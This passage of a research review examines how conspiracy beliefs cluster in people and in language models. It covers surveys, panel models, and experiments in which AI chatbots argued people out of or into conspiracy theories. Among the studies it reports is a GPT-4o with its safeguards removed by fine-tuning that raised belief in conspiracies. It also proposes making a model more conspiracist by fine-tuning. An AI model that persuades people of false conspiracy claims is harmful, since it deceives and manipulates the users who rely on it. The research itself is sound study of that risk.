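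In October 2020 the team asked 2,015 adults about sixteen theories, seven of them new. Two dimensions again fitted the data well (stress = 0.045). Belief in QAnon, a theory that a malevolent deep state secretly controls the government, lay towards the antisocial end.

Enders and colleagues do not present the two dimensions or six groups of theories as permanent. They expect that a survey with more theories about aliens and psychic powers would produce another group. A survey without partisan theories would presumably lose the left-right dimension. The choice of theories also affects what seems to go with conspiracy belief. Believers in the Republican, medical and least popular theories trusted the government less than other people did, while believers in the two most popular theories trusted it more. The other two groups showed no clear relationship with trust, but general conspiracism went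 with belief in all six.

### One trait or several facets?

One factor and two dimensions are compatible if belief in a theory depends both on general conspiracism and on what the theory claims. Imhoff (2024) uses this point in *On the Usefulness of the Conspiracy Mentality Concept* to argue for measuring conspiracism with general statements. Answers to a question about a climate hoax reflect conservatism as well as suspicion, and so will the total score for a list of theories unless the theories balance one another politically. Similarly, if researchers ask mainly about obviously false claims, conspiracism scores will correlate with poor reasoning, even though a few conspiracy theories are true and people who reason well accept them.

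Imhoff was replying to the psychologist Kenzo Nera, who pointed out that even the general scales mix different ideas and suggested treating conspiracism as several facets. Imhoff agrees that researchers could separate the facets, but compares conspiracism to extraversion. People who often phone their friends also tend to feel comfortable with strangers. One doesn't logically imply the other, and the concept of extraversion is useful because it captures this pattern. On this view, the number of dimensions is partly a choice, and splitting conspiracism is worthwhile only if the parts predict or explain substantially more than the whole.

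The same commentary distinguishes the constituents of conspiracism, which are part of what the term means, from its associates, which only correlate with it. Anti-elitism is a constituent, because agreeing that "those at the top do whatever they want" already expresses it. Low trust in people generally is an associate, because researchers could discover its link to conspiracism only by measuring it. By this standard, the link between conspiracism and populism is partly true by definition, while the link with antisocial traits is an empirical finding.

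### Other samples and other countries

The American figures for antisocial traits are fairly typical. *The conspiratorial mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) combined 170 studies with a total of 158,473 participants. Conspiracism had an average correlation of 0.22 with narcissism, 0.28 with antagonism (a trait that includes callousness and manipulativeness) and 0.19 with physical aggression, but the antagonism average comes from only four studies and the aggression average from only three. March and Springer (2019) surveyed 230 people and found that Machiavellianism and one form of psychopathy also predicted conspiracy belief.

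Fear and suspicion are more closely related to conspiracism than antisocial traits are. In the meta-analysis by Bowes and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.34 for paranoia, 0.39 for believing that the world is dangerous and 0.56 for seeing other social groups as a threat, though the last figure varied widely between studies. The five broad traits in most personality tests (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) were barely related to conspiracism, with average correlations no larger than 0.07. Goreis and Voracek (2019), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs*, had already found little or no relationship with these traits.

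The evidence on ideology fits the American surveys less well. Bowes and colleagues found that conspiracist belief had an average correlation of 0.22 with right-wing authoritarianism (obedience to authority combined with hostility to people who defy convention) and 0.20 with social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others). Conservatives tend to score higher on both, though neither is the same as supporting a right-wing party.

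Some of this link comes from the content of the theories, as we would expect from Imhoff's argument. Social dominance orientation correlated at 0.14 with general conspiracism, 0.25 with belief in specific theories and 0.53 with theories that accuse an outgroup, such as Jews, of plotting. Narcissism, however, correlated slightly more strongly with general conspiracism (0.24) than with specific theories (0.19), so the antisocial link does not depend on asking about offensive theories.

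However, general questions do not always remove the link with ideology. *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* reports two studies of Americans in which conservatism correlated at 0.21 to 0.31 with scores on the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire. Leaving out the one statement that mentions the government made little difference. These correlations are much larger than the 0.066 between the two factors in the 2019 survey. Differences in samples and questions are a more likely explanation than the influence of a politician such as Trump, which Uscinski and colleagues could offer. They carried out their own surveys during Trump's presidency and found almost no conservative tilt.

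Results also vary between countries. *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs* describes inconsistent findings on ideology, perhaps because political cultures differ, but notes that conspiracy beliefs tend to be more closely associated with the political extremes. A linear correlation can miss this pattern. If conspiracism rose equally towards the far left and the far right, its correlation with left-right position would be zero, even though moderates were less conspiracist than people at either extreme.

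The link with populism also appears outside the United States. In *Conspiracy Mentality*, a paper from the Slovak Academy of Sciences, Loziak and Havrillová (2024) found that anti-elitism and support for popular sovereignty predicted conspiracism, as did mistrust of experts and feeling worse off than one deserves. *Anti-establishment sentiments* draws on four large studies, three of them multinational, and links both populism and conspiracism to feeling threatened. The source of the threat may matter, since Pedrazzani (2026) reports that some crises are more strongly associated with anti-establishment attitudes than others. Circumstances can also make suspicion reasonable, and Imhoff cites evidence that conspiracism is more pronounced in countries with more corruption.

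### What a model would have to show

A researcher could make a language model more conspiracist by prompting, steering or fine-tuning, and then give it questionnaires like these. If the model's traits cluster as they do in people, its other scores should change roughly as follows.

| Measure | Correlation in people | Expected change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Good-against-evil view of politics | 0.54 | Clear rise |
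| Populism | 0.38 to 0.50 | Clear rise |
| Paranoia | 0.34 | Moderate rise |
| Support for political violence | 0.26 | Small rise |
| Dark triad traits | 0.19 to 0.25 | Small rise |
| Left-right position | 0.07 | Little or no change |

The paranoia figure is a meta-analytic correlation with conspiracism, and the other figures come from the 2019 survey. The figures for populism and the good-against-evil view are loadings of single statements on the anti-establishment factor, so full scales would probably correlate more strongly with that factor.

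The ranking of these changes by size is a better test than their exact sizes, because the human figures describe differences between people, not the effects of changing anyone. Conspiracist belief in people is only weakly linked to antisocial traits, so a model that became as callous as it became populist would not match the human pattern, even if every score moved in the expected direction. A model that became much more populist but no more antisocial would be a closer match.

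The prediction about left-right position is the least certain. A small shift to the right would be consistent with some human studies, but a large one would not. Researchers should also check whether the model has become more extreme in either direction, since shifts to the left in some answers and to the right in others could cancel out. The intervention used to make the model more conspiracist should be politically neutral, because a model that learns to call climate change a hoax may move to the right because its view of climate policy has changed, even if it has not become more suspicious of secret plots.

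## Does gaining or losing one conspiracy belief change the others?

Gaining or losing one conspiracy belief probably changes the others, but not by much. The best evidence comes from experiments in which an AI chatbot talked people out of a conspiracy theory, or into one. Their other conspiracy beliefs tended to move in the same direction, and in the earliest of these experiments, those beliefs moved about a fifth as far as the one discussed. Surveys that follow people over time suggest an even weaker effect, and researchers disagree about whether those surveys show any effect.

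Williams and colleagues (2022) favoured a belief network, which predicts that adopting one conspiracy belief makes a person more likely to adopt others. A latent factor model predicts this only if the person has also become more suspicious in general. Williams and colleagues surveyed their participants only once, so they could not observe any change.

### One theory as a gateway

In *A gateway conspiracy?*, Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people twice during the COVID-19 pandemic to study how their beliefs changed. In June 2020, they asked 501 Americans whether they believed someone had introduced the virus for sinister purposes and whether they believed someone was exaggerating its danger. Participants also answered ten questions from the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale. Six months later, 107 of them answered five of those ten questions again.

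People who had believed the COVID-19 theories more strongly scored higher on conspiracism at follow-up than others who had started with the same score (a standardized coefficient of 0.38). They were also more likely to believe there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election, even after the researchers adjusted for political orientation and earlier conspiracism. In a British sample of 1,037 people, the coefficient for conspiracism was 0.16.

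These coefficients probably overstate the gateway effect, because a questionnaire is a noisy measure of conspiracism. The British scores from March and December 2020 correlated at 0.60. Suppose nobody's conspiracism had changed and the correlation fell short of 1 only because of noise. Belief in the COVID-19 claims would then correlate equally with both sets of scores, at about 0.25 (the actual correlations were 0.22 and 0.29). Among people with the same March score, those who believed the claims would tend to have March scores that were too low by chance, so their December scores would tend to be higher. The regression would then give a coefficient of about 0.11 without any change in conspiracism.

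Noise doesn't fully explain the results, because the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.29 and belief in the claims also predicted the simple difference between a person's two conspiracism scores (0.12). But the British participants rated the COVID-19 claims a month after the first conspiracism questionnaire, so anything that made people more suspicious in April 2020 could have raised both their belief in the claims and their later conspiracism. The claims were that a laboratory in Wuhan had developed the virus and that it was no more dangerous than flu, and a person could accept either without believing in a plot. The researchers also didn't ask about COVID-19 again at the end of either study, so they couldn't test whether conspiracism leads to specific beliefs instead.

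### Following the same people every month

Williams, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory Lead a Person to …*, used a design that deals better with lasting differences between people. They surveyed 498 people in Australia and New Zealand every month for seven months, then 978 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom every month for thirteen months. Participants used a five-point scale to rate ten theories in the first study and eleven in the second, including claims that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips and that governments add fluoride to water to control minds.

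The researchers analysed the answers with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which divides each answer into three parts:

answer = average for the month + the person's usual distance from the average + this month's deviation

The middle part is the random intercept. It stays the same throughout the study, so it absorbs whatever makes one person generally more credulous than another, including a latent factor that doesn't change. The model looks for effects of one belief on another only in the monthly deviations. With two beliefs, A and B, the equation for B is:

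deviation in B = a × last month's deviation in B + b × last month's deviation in A + remainder

The coefficient b is the cross-lagged effect of A on B. Suppose a woman usually answers 2 to the questions about September 11 and fluoride, but one month she answers 3 about September 11. If b is 0.03, the model predicts that her fluoride answer the following month will be 0.03 points above its usual level. Someone who answers 4 to both questions every month adds to the correlation between the two beliefs in an ordinary survey, but doesn't help estimate b, because their answers never deviate from their usual level.

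With ten theories there are 90 of these coefficients, because each theory can affect nine others. *New research supports the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking* (Dolan, 2025), a news report that includes an interview with Williams, gives typical values of a few hundredths of a point. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but their average was positive and significant. For the second study, the researchers stated in advance that even one significantly negative coefficient could refute their hypothesis. They found none, and one positive coefficient remained significant after correction. The average was again small and positive.

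Small monthly effects can accumulate if a new belief lasts. If belief A stayed one point above its usual level indefinitely, belief B would settle b / (1 − a) points above its own, where b is A's effect on B the next month and a is the share of B's deviation that carries over each month. With b at 0.03 and a at 0.5, B would settle 0.06 points higher. Williams told Dolan that gaining one conspiracy belief probably does make people more likely to gain others, "but only very slightly".

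Even this conclusion assumes that no outside influence on these beliefs changes over time, because the random intercept removes only influences that stay constant. If someone adopted two conspiracy beliefs from a new podcast that discussed September 11 in March and fluoride in April, the model would wrongly attribute the second belief to the first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such influences, and they became more careful about causal language before publication. They wrote in the preprint, *Increased belief in one conspiracy theory leads to increased belief in others*, that a rise in one belief did on average "lead to" a rise in others, but used "predict" in the published abstract.

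### The same data under other models

*Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* reports a reanalysis of the data with two other kinds of model. A latent change score model estimates whether the level of one belief predicts the change in another between surveys. A STARTS model (stable trait, autoregressive trait and state) splits each answer into a part that never changes, a part that changes slowly and a part that lasts only one survey, such as the effect of carelessness. Depending on the model, belief in one theory seemed to increase belief in others, decrease it or make no difference.

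Opposite results like these can come from the same data even if neither belief affects the other. Suppose some people are in a suspicious mood in March, so they score unusually high on both the September 11 and fluoride questions, and the mood passes by April. An analysis of simple changes will show that fluoride scores fall after high September 11 scores. An analysis that compares people with the same fluoride score in March may show a rise, for the same reason as in the gateway study: the September 11 score adds information about how suspicious a person usually is.

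The reanalysis concluded that the original effects may be spurious and that causal claims were premature. Williams and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism seems right, since the choice between these models depends partly on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. It doesn't show that beliefs have no effect on one another. However, a strong effect would probably have had the same sign in most of the models, so any month-to-month effect is likely to be weak.

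### Beliefs that hardly move

One reason for the uncertainty is that the beliefs change very little. In a master's thesis supervised by Williams, *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, Bale (2026) analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people. These participants came from the same three countries as those in the thirteen-month study and also rated eleven theories, so the two samples probably overlap.

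Bale measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than from people changing their answers over time. The share was 73 to 83 per cent for single questions on the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire and 76 to 86 per cent for single theories. Some of the rest is just inconsistent answering. When Bale used a model to isolate what the questions in each set had in common, the shares rose to 91 per cent for general conspiracism and 96 per cent for belief in specific theories.

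Psychologists such as Imhoff had expected specific beliefs to be the less stable of the two, because they depend on events in the news. Bale found that they were slightly more stable. Unpopular theories may account for part of this stability, since a person who firmly rejects the microchip theory 25 times counts as perfectly stable.

These figures help to explain how conspiracy beliefs can correlate substantially across people when monthly effects are close to zero. Almost all of the correlation must come from differences between people that existed before the first survey. Those differences could reflect a fixed disposition (a latent factor), or people's beliefs could have influenced one another years earlier and then stabilized. Beliefs in a stable network don't change until something disturbs them, so two years of uneventful surveys can't distinguish such a network from a latent factor,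 but an experiment can introduce the disturbance needed.

### Talking people out of a theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarized the theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it below 50 did not continue. In the first of two experiments, 60 per cent of the remaining participants discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and instructed to change their minds. The others talked to it about a neutral topic. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

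In the first experiment, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. The effect in the first experiment had not changed significantly at follow-ups ten days and two months later.

Participants in the first experiment also rated fifteen well-known theories before and after the conversation. In the treatment group, average belief in these fell by 3.05 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.20 to 3.90), which is 18 per cent of the effect on the chosen theory. The spillover is larger as a proportion of starting belief, which fell by 8.2 per cent for the fifteen theories and 21.4 per cent for the chosen one, because belief in the fifteen started lower, at about 37 points on average. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a later paper from the same group,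 reports a slightly smaller spillover of 2.46 points.

In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data, which left 2,044 people in the main analyses of the two experiments. They kept their conclusions, including a fall of about 20 per cent in the chosen belief and a smaller fall in unrelated ones. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis.

Some of the 3.05 points may not be spillover. About 300 participants had chosen a theory that closely resembled one of the fifteen, and their rating of the listed version fell by 12 points more in the treatment group. If the average includes those ratings, they would account for about 0.3 points of it.

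A more serious complication is that the researchers told the AI to make participants' beliefs less conspiratorial, as well as to persuade them that the chosen theory lacked support. It may therefore have argued that large plots are hard to keep secret, or that coincidences are common, and such arguments apply to any conspiracy theory. The conversation was not an ideal intervention on one belief, because it could have reduced general conspiracism directly.

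### Talking people into one

The effect also works in the other direction. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it.

The first of three experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed by fine-tuning. This version raised belief by nearly 14 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by about 12 when it argued against one. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.2 points but raised it by only 4.8.

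Participants also answered the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale before and after the conversation. In all three experiments, scores rose among people who heard a case for their theory and fell among those who heard a case against it. Costello and colleagues describe these shifts as small for ordinary GPT-4o and somewhat smaller when it had to be accurate.

These experiments had no control group that discussed a neutral topic, so part of either shift could come from answering the same questions twice. But repetition alone can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions, because it would have affected both in the same way. A change in trust in AI can't explain it either, because trust rose in both groups.

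This spillover differs somewhat from the one in the 2024 experiment because the scale's statements name no particular event. A higher score means that people had become more conspiracist in general, at least while they were answering, but it doesn't show that they had accepted any other particular theory. A person who has just come to believe in one cover-up also has a good reason to agree that governments hide things.

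At the end, the researchers told everyone who had heard a case for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second chatbot corrected the first one's claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the chosen theory to about 6 points below its starting level. The researchers did not measure general conspiracism again after the correction. If it had stayed high after belief in the chosen theory fell, that would have been evidence that the conversation had changed a lasting disposition.

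### Does the effect carry over to new events?

Spillover that people report minutes after a conversation could be temporary, or an attempt to appear consistent. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) waited longer and asked about events that happened after the conversations. They ran one experiment just after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI, read a list of facts, or debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better pets. Compared with the debate about pets, discussing the conspiracy lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment.

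Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities found another gunman on his property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident. Those who had discussed the first with the AI had about half the odds of holding each of two beliefs: that only a few powerful people would ever know the truth, and that most people would never learn it. But the incidents were very similar, so participants may have applied what they had learned about the first to the second without becoming less conspiracist.

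In a follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the researchers ran a harder test by asking 872 returning believers about an attack on a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan, which had no obvious connection with Kirk. The earlier conversation lowered conspiracy beliefs about the church attack by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. People who had had that conversation also agreed less with five general conspiracist statements than the control groups did, but the 3.3-point difference was barely significant. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people who came back and people who didn't, it shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

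About 12 per cent of the change in people's belief about Kirk showed up a month later in their beliefs about the church attack, and 19 per cent in their agreement with the general statements. The second figure is close to the 18 per cent from the 2024 experiment. But the researchers treat it only as suggestive, because it comes from comparing people who changed their minds by different amounts, and those amounts were not randomly assigned.

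### A common cause, or beliefs that affect each other?

The table compares the direct effects with the spillovers, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| AI conversation about | Chosen theory | Other beliefs | Spillover as a share of the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory the person believed (2024) | −16.8 | −3.05 on fifteen well-known theories, straight afterwards | 18% |
| The murder of Charlie Kirk | −7.5 | −3.3 on general statements, a month later (−2.3 after adjustment) | 45% (31%) |
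| The murder of Charlie Kirk | −7.5 | −0.5 on the church attack, a month later | 6% |

The 18 per cent figure is the most reliable of these. The confidence interval for the general statements in the Kirk follow-up ranges from almost no effect to a fall of 6.6 points, and the interval for the church attack includes both a fall of 3.3 points and a rise of 2.4. Even so, conspiracy beliefs appear to be more closely connected than ordinary political opinions. In Coppock and Green's experiments with opinion pieces, the average spillover was close to zero.

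A latent factor can explain a spillover of 18 per cent if the conversation lowered the factor a little. If every theory depends on the factor equally, that change would have lowered belief in the chosen theory by 3.05 points, the same amount as in the other theories. The remaining 13.75 points of the fall in the chosen theory would come from arguments that affected only that theory.

A belief network can also account for the spillover. With symmetrical links and similar scales, the spillover should be about equal to the correlation between the beliefs. The average correlation in Goertzel's telephone survey was 0.28, which would predict a spillover of 28 per cent. That is higher than 18 per cent, but the two figures come from different theories and samples, and a gap of this size is weak evidence against a network.

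In the experiments, belief in the theory people discussed with the AI fell most, and their other conspiracy beliefs fell much less. That the other beliefs fell at all is evidence against the idea that conspiracy beliefs are merely symptoms of a disposition that never changes. That they fell much less is evidence against the idea that the AI worked mainly by making people less suspicious in general, since the other beliefs should then have fallen almost as far as the chosen one.

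In all three 2026 experiments that tested arguments both for and against a theory, people already high in conspiracism were harder to talk out of it. In the 2024 experiments, the effect among the most conspiracist tenth of participants was 9.1 points, smaller than average but still substantial. Goertzel's account predicts some resistance, because a belief should be harder to dislodge when many others support it. But a generally suspicious person may also distrust the chatbot's evidence, even if their beliefs don't support one another.

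A more informative experiment would restrict the AI to the facts of a single case and record which other beliefs changed. If beliefs influence one another directly, rebutting a theory about vaccines should affect belief in other medical theories the most. If they share a latent factor, it should most affect belief in the theories that correlate most strongly with general conspiracism, whatever their topic.

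## When a model is given one conspiracy belief, which others does it express?

A model whose prompt lists many conspiracy beliefs on one theme will usually express conspiracy beliefs on other themes too. There is less evidence on single beliefs. In the main study, telling a model that a person held one conspiracy belief made its answers about that person's other conspiracy beliefs only slightly more accurate. In both kinds of experiment the model has to imagine a person, so the results may reflect what it knows about conspiracy theorists more than its own character.

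### A whole list of beliefs in the prompt

Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025), in *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, collected statements from four questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiracism in people. They removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 126 statements into five themes: nothing is a coincidence, secret groups hold power, scientists should not be trusted, the truth is hidden from the public, and aliens visit the Earth. The smallest theme, alien visits, had 7 statements, and the largest, hidden truth, had 47.

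Four models whose weights anyone can download rated the statements one at a time, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The models were Qwen3, Mistral Small and two versions of Gemma 3, one with its safeguards removed. With no beliefs in the prompt, average agreement was 3.8 for hidden truth, 3.4 for the absence of coincidences and 2.2 for UFOs.

The score of 3.8 is less alarming than it looks, because many people also accept one of the statements about hidden truth, that politicians usually conceal their true motives. Lukić and colleagues found that 91 per cent of the Serbian students they surveyed accepted it. In the human data that Corso and colleagues use for comparison, people averaged 4.05 on this statement and the models 3.9. The models differed more from people on the statement that apparently unconnected events often result from secret activities (3.8,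 against 2.88 for people).

The researchers then added a list of statements from one theme to the prompt, under the heading "Beliefs", and asked the model to predict the answers to the rest. They tested each of the five lists on seven sets of questions, one for each theme and two controls, for a total of 35 combinations. When the list and the questions came from the same theme, they put 80 per cent of that theme's statements in the prompt and tested the model on the other 20.

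Average agreement rose above 4.5 for all five themes despite the models' safeguards. It rose by at least 2.3 points for UFOs and 0.7 for hidden truth, but agreement with hidden truth started so high that it could have risen by at most 1.2 points. The sizes of the increases are therefore a poor guide to which themes are most closely connected.

Results for each combination of list and theme would be a better guide, but Corso and colleagues publish only averages, even in their appendix. A reader cannot tell whether a list about untrustworthy scientists makes a model believe in UFOs as readily as a list about secret rulers does. If a theme's average of 4.5 counts the five lists equally, then even if the list from the same theme produced a perfect 5, the other four must have averaged at least (5 × 4.5 − 5) / 4 = 4.375. So beliefs carried over strongly between themes, although any one list could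 have had a much weaker effect than the rest.

One control set consisted of odd questions unrelated to conspiracies. Answers to these barely changed, so the models had not simply started to agree with everything. The other control set measured actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. People who score higher on this tend to be less conspiracist, but the models' scores rose slightly. Many conspiracy theorists would call themselves open-minded, and Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate open-mindedness with a taste for alternative explanations.

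The study did not measure populism, antisocial traits or left-right position, so it tests only a small part of the human pattern. It also does not test the effect of a single belief. Anyone who accepts several dozen statements about hidden truth must be near the top of any scale of conspiracism, so we should expect them to score high on the other themes too.

### One belief at a time

In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) put single beliefs in the prompt, though with models that are now well out of date. They started from a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 claims about history, science, religion, politics and the supernatural, from certainly false to certainly true. An earlier factor analysis of the answers had grouped the claims under nine uncorrelated factors.

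For each person in the survey, the researchers instructed a model to play someone of the same age, sex, education, income and politics. They told it that person's opinion on one claim and asked for its opinion on others. If the model had learned which beliefs go together in people, knowing that opinion should bring its answers closer to the real person's when the claims belong to the same group, but not otherwise.

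When ChatGPT was given only a person's background, its answers differed from the person's real ones by an average of 1.70 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The error fell to 1.34 when it was also given an opinion from the same group of opinions, but only to 1.67 when the opinion came from another group. The improvement was largest for supernatural beliefs. When ChatGPT was told whether a person believed in talking to the dead, its average error on ghosts, astrology and similar claims fell from 2.58 to 1.26.

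The improvement for conspiracy theories was much smaller.

| Model | Background only | Background and an unrelated belief | Background and one conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.00 |

*Average error in predicting a person's other conspiracy beliefs, in points.*

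These figures rest on very few questions. The conspiracy group contained only four claims: explosives in the twin towers, a second gunman in the Kennedy assassination, Roosevelt's foreknowledge of Pearl Harbor, and vaccines causing autism. One went into the prompt, which left three to predict. The factor analysis put other well-known conspiracy theories in different groups, placing the alien crash at Roswell with ghosts, the faked moon landing with psychic powers, and Barack Obama's birthplace with claims about Donald Trump. The grouping depends on what else the survey asks about, as it does in the map that Enders and colleagues drew.

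A model could also have improved its score by repeating the opinion in the prompt, since opinions within a group are correlated. To check this, Chuang and colleagues gave the models two opposite wordings of each opinion, one to call true and one to call false. ChatGPT improved about as much as before, but Llama lost roughly two-fifths of its improvement, so some of Llama's original improvement probably came from repetition.

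The study measured how close a model's answers came to a real person's. Answers can change without getting closer, so the study does not establish that an unrelated belief leaves a model's other opinions unchanged. Llama's average error across all nine groups rose from 1.91 to 2.16 when the prompt contained an unrelated belief, which means some of its answers must have moved further from the real person's.

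### How much one opinion reveals about the next

Even a perfect forecaster could not predict a person's opinion very well from their other opinions, because people's opinions constrain one another only loosely. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used votes from Debate.org, a website where people took sides on topics from abortion to superhero fights. They fine-tuned a language model to place opinions in a space where those often held by the same people lay close together. They then predicted a person's vote in a new debate by choosing the side nearer to the average of that person's earlier opinions.

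Predicting that a person would choose the nearer side was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were more accurate for people who had voted often, and more accurate for religion than for sport. When one side was about two and a half times as far from the person as the other, people almost always chose the nearer side, but few debates had a difference that large.

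Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, gave the same task to nine open-weight models without training them for it. They gave the models a person's background, that person's earlier opinions (16 on average), both, or neither.

| What the model knew | All topics | Politics | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Background | 56.0 | 57.5 | 63.1 |
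| Earlier opinions | 56.5 | 56.8 | 62.3 |
| Both | 57.8 | 58.5 | 65.7 |

The scores are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which guessing gets about 50. Adding a person's earlier opinions raised the score by six points when the model knew nothing else about the person, but by less than two when it already had the person's background. Prediction was difficult partly because the votes are noisy and many concern trivial matters. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Malone and colleagues had no human forecasters to compare them with. Still, two independent methods produced similar scores, and neither suggests that knowing some of a person's opinions is enough to predict many of the others.

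### Simulated people are too consistent

When a model plays many different people, their opinions are more tightly connected than real people's. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly among the simulated respondents as among the real ones. Party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. In Converse's terms, static constraint was far too high, and Bang and colleagues compare the simulated respondents to a population of ideologues.

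More capable models do not seem to avoid the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent model and the strongest of the three, produced the most extreme figures. However, it answered all of a respondent's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, while the other two models answered each question separately.

A latent factor model suggests how the excess could arise. Suppose two opinions each have a loading of 0.5 on a factor such as party loyalty. Their correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The factor accounts for 0.25 of the variance in each answer and the remainder for 0.75. If a language model gets the factor right but gives the remainders half the spread they should have, their variance falls to a quarter of 0.75, or 0.1875. The correlation rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1875) = 0.57, more than twice the true figure, even though the language model has not exaggerated the effect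 of party.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found evidence that models lose the part of a person's answers that is individual to them. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real Europeans and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The simulated answers were closer than the real ones to the typical answer for a given profile, but correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the answers of the person behind the profile. The profile also accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as in the real ones, so these models also exaggerated what people with the same profile have in common.

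Suchecki and Florès also estimated how many independent dimensions the answers spanned. Their measure ranges from 1, if all 15 answers rise and fall together, to 15, if they are unrelated. Real people's answers spanned 9.7 dimensions, and the simulated answers spanned 5.0 to 5.3. A factor analysis of simulated respondents would therefore probably yield fewer and stronger factors than exist in people.

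Bang and colleagues found that making the model's answers more random lowers the correlations but produces respondents who contradict themselves. With one model, respondents varied by such methods were only 33 to 59 per cent as reliable in repeating their answers as people who retook the survey after ten days. It worked better to give each simulated person a few lasting disagreements with their own party, as real people apparently have, and to give more of them to people who take little interest in politics. Together with some statistical adjustment, this brought the correlations between unrelated issues in one survey down to 1.10 times the human level without making the answers much less stable.

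None of those surveys was about conspiracy theories. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using surveys of 1,571 Americans and South Koreans about false claims, including that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Among the real respondents, believing such claims correlated with willingness to share them at 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. Models answering as the same people overstated this correlation, relied too heavily on a person's attitudes and largely ignored whom the person talked to.

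Simulated respondents can show connections that researchers do not find in people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examined seven indirect effects of one survey measure on another that were not statistically significant in people, and four of them were significant in the models' answers. Those four effects may exist in people and have gone undetected, but four out of seven is a large share. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) modelled simulated physicists and philosophers of science on more than 500 real ones, and the simulated group held more coherent views about science.

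If simulated believers' answers correlate strongly, some of the correlation probably comes from a general fault of simulated respondents and has nothing to do with conspiracy theories. A fair comparison with human conspiracism would test whether, in the same simulated sample, correlations among conspiracy beliefs exceed the human figures by more than correlations among unrelated opinions do.

### Does the model have the pattern, or only know it?

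Corso and colleagues told their models to "predict" the answers of a person with the listed beliefs. Someone can do this without sharing those beliefs, so the answers don't show that the models hold them. The prompt that listed no beliefs also asked for a prediction, so the score of 3.8 for hidden truth may be the models' estimate of what people typically answer. Chuang and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion, but only after telling it that it was playing a real person.

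Models seem to have the knowledge they would need to reproduce the way human beliefs go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) surveyed 376 Americans on 64 statements about society, then gave GPT-4o one answer at a time and had it predict another. The associations between statements implied by its predictions correlated at 0.77 with those in the survey. The correlation was still 0.72 for pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o was not just matching similar statements.

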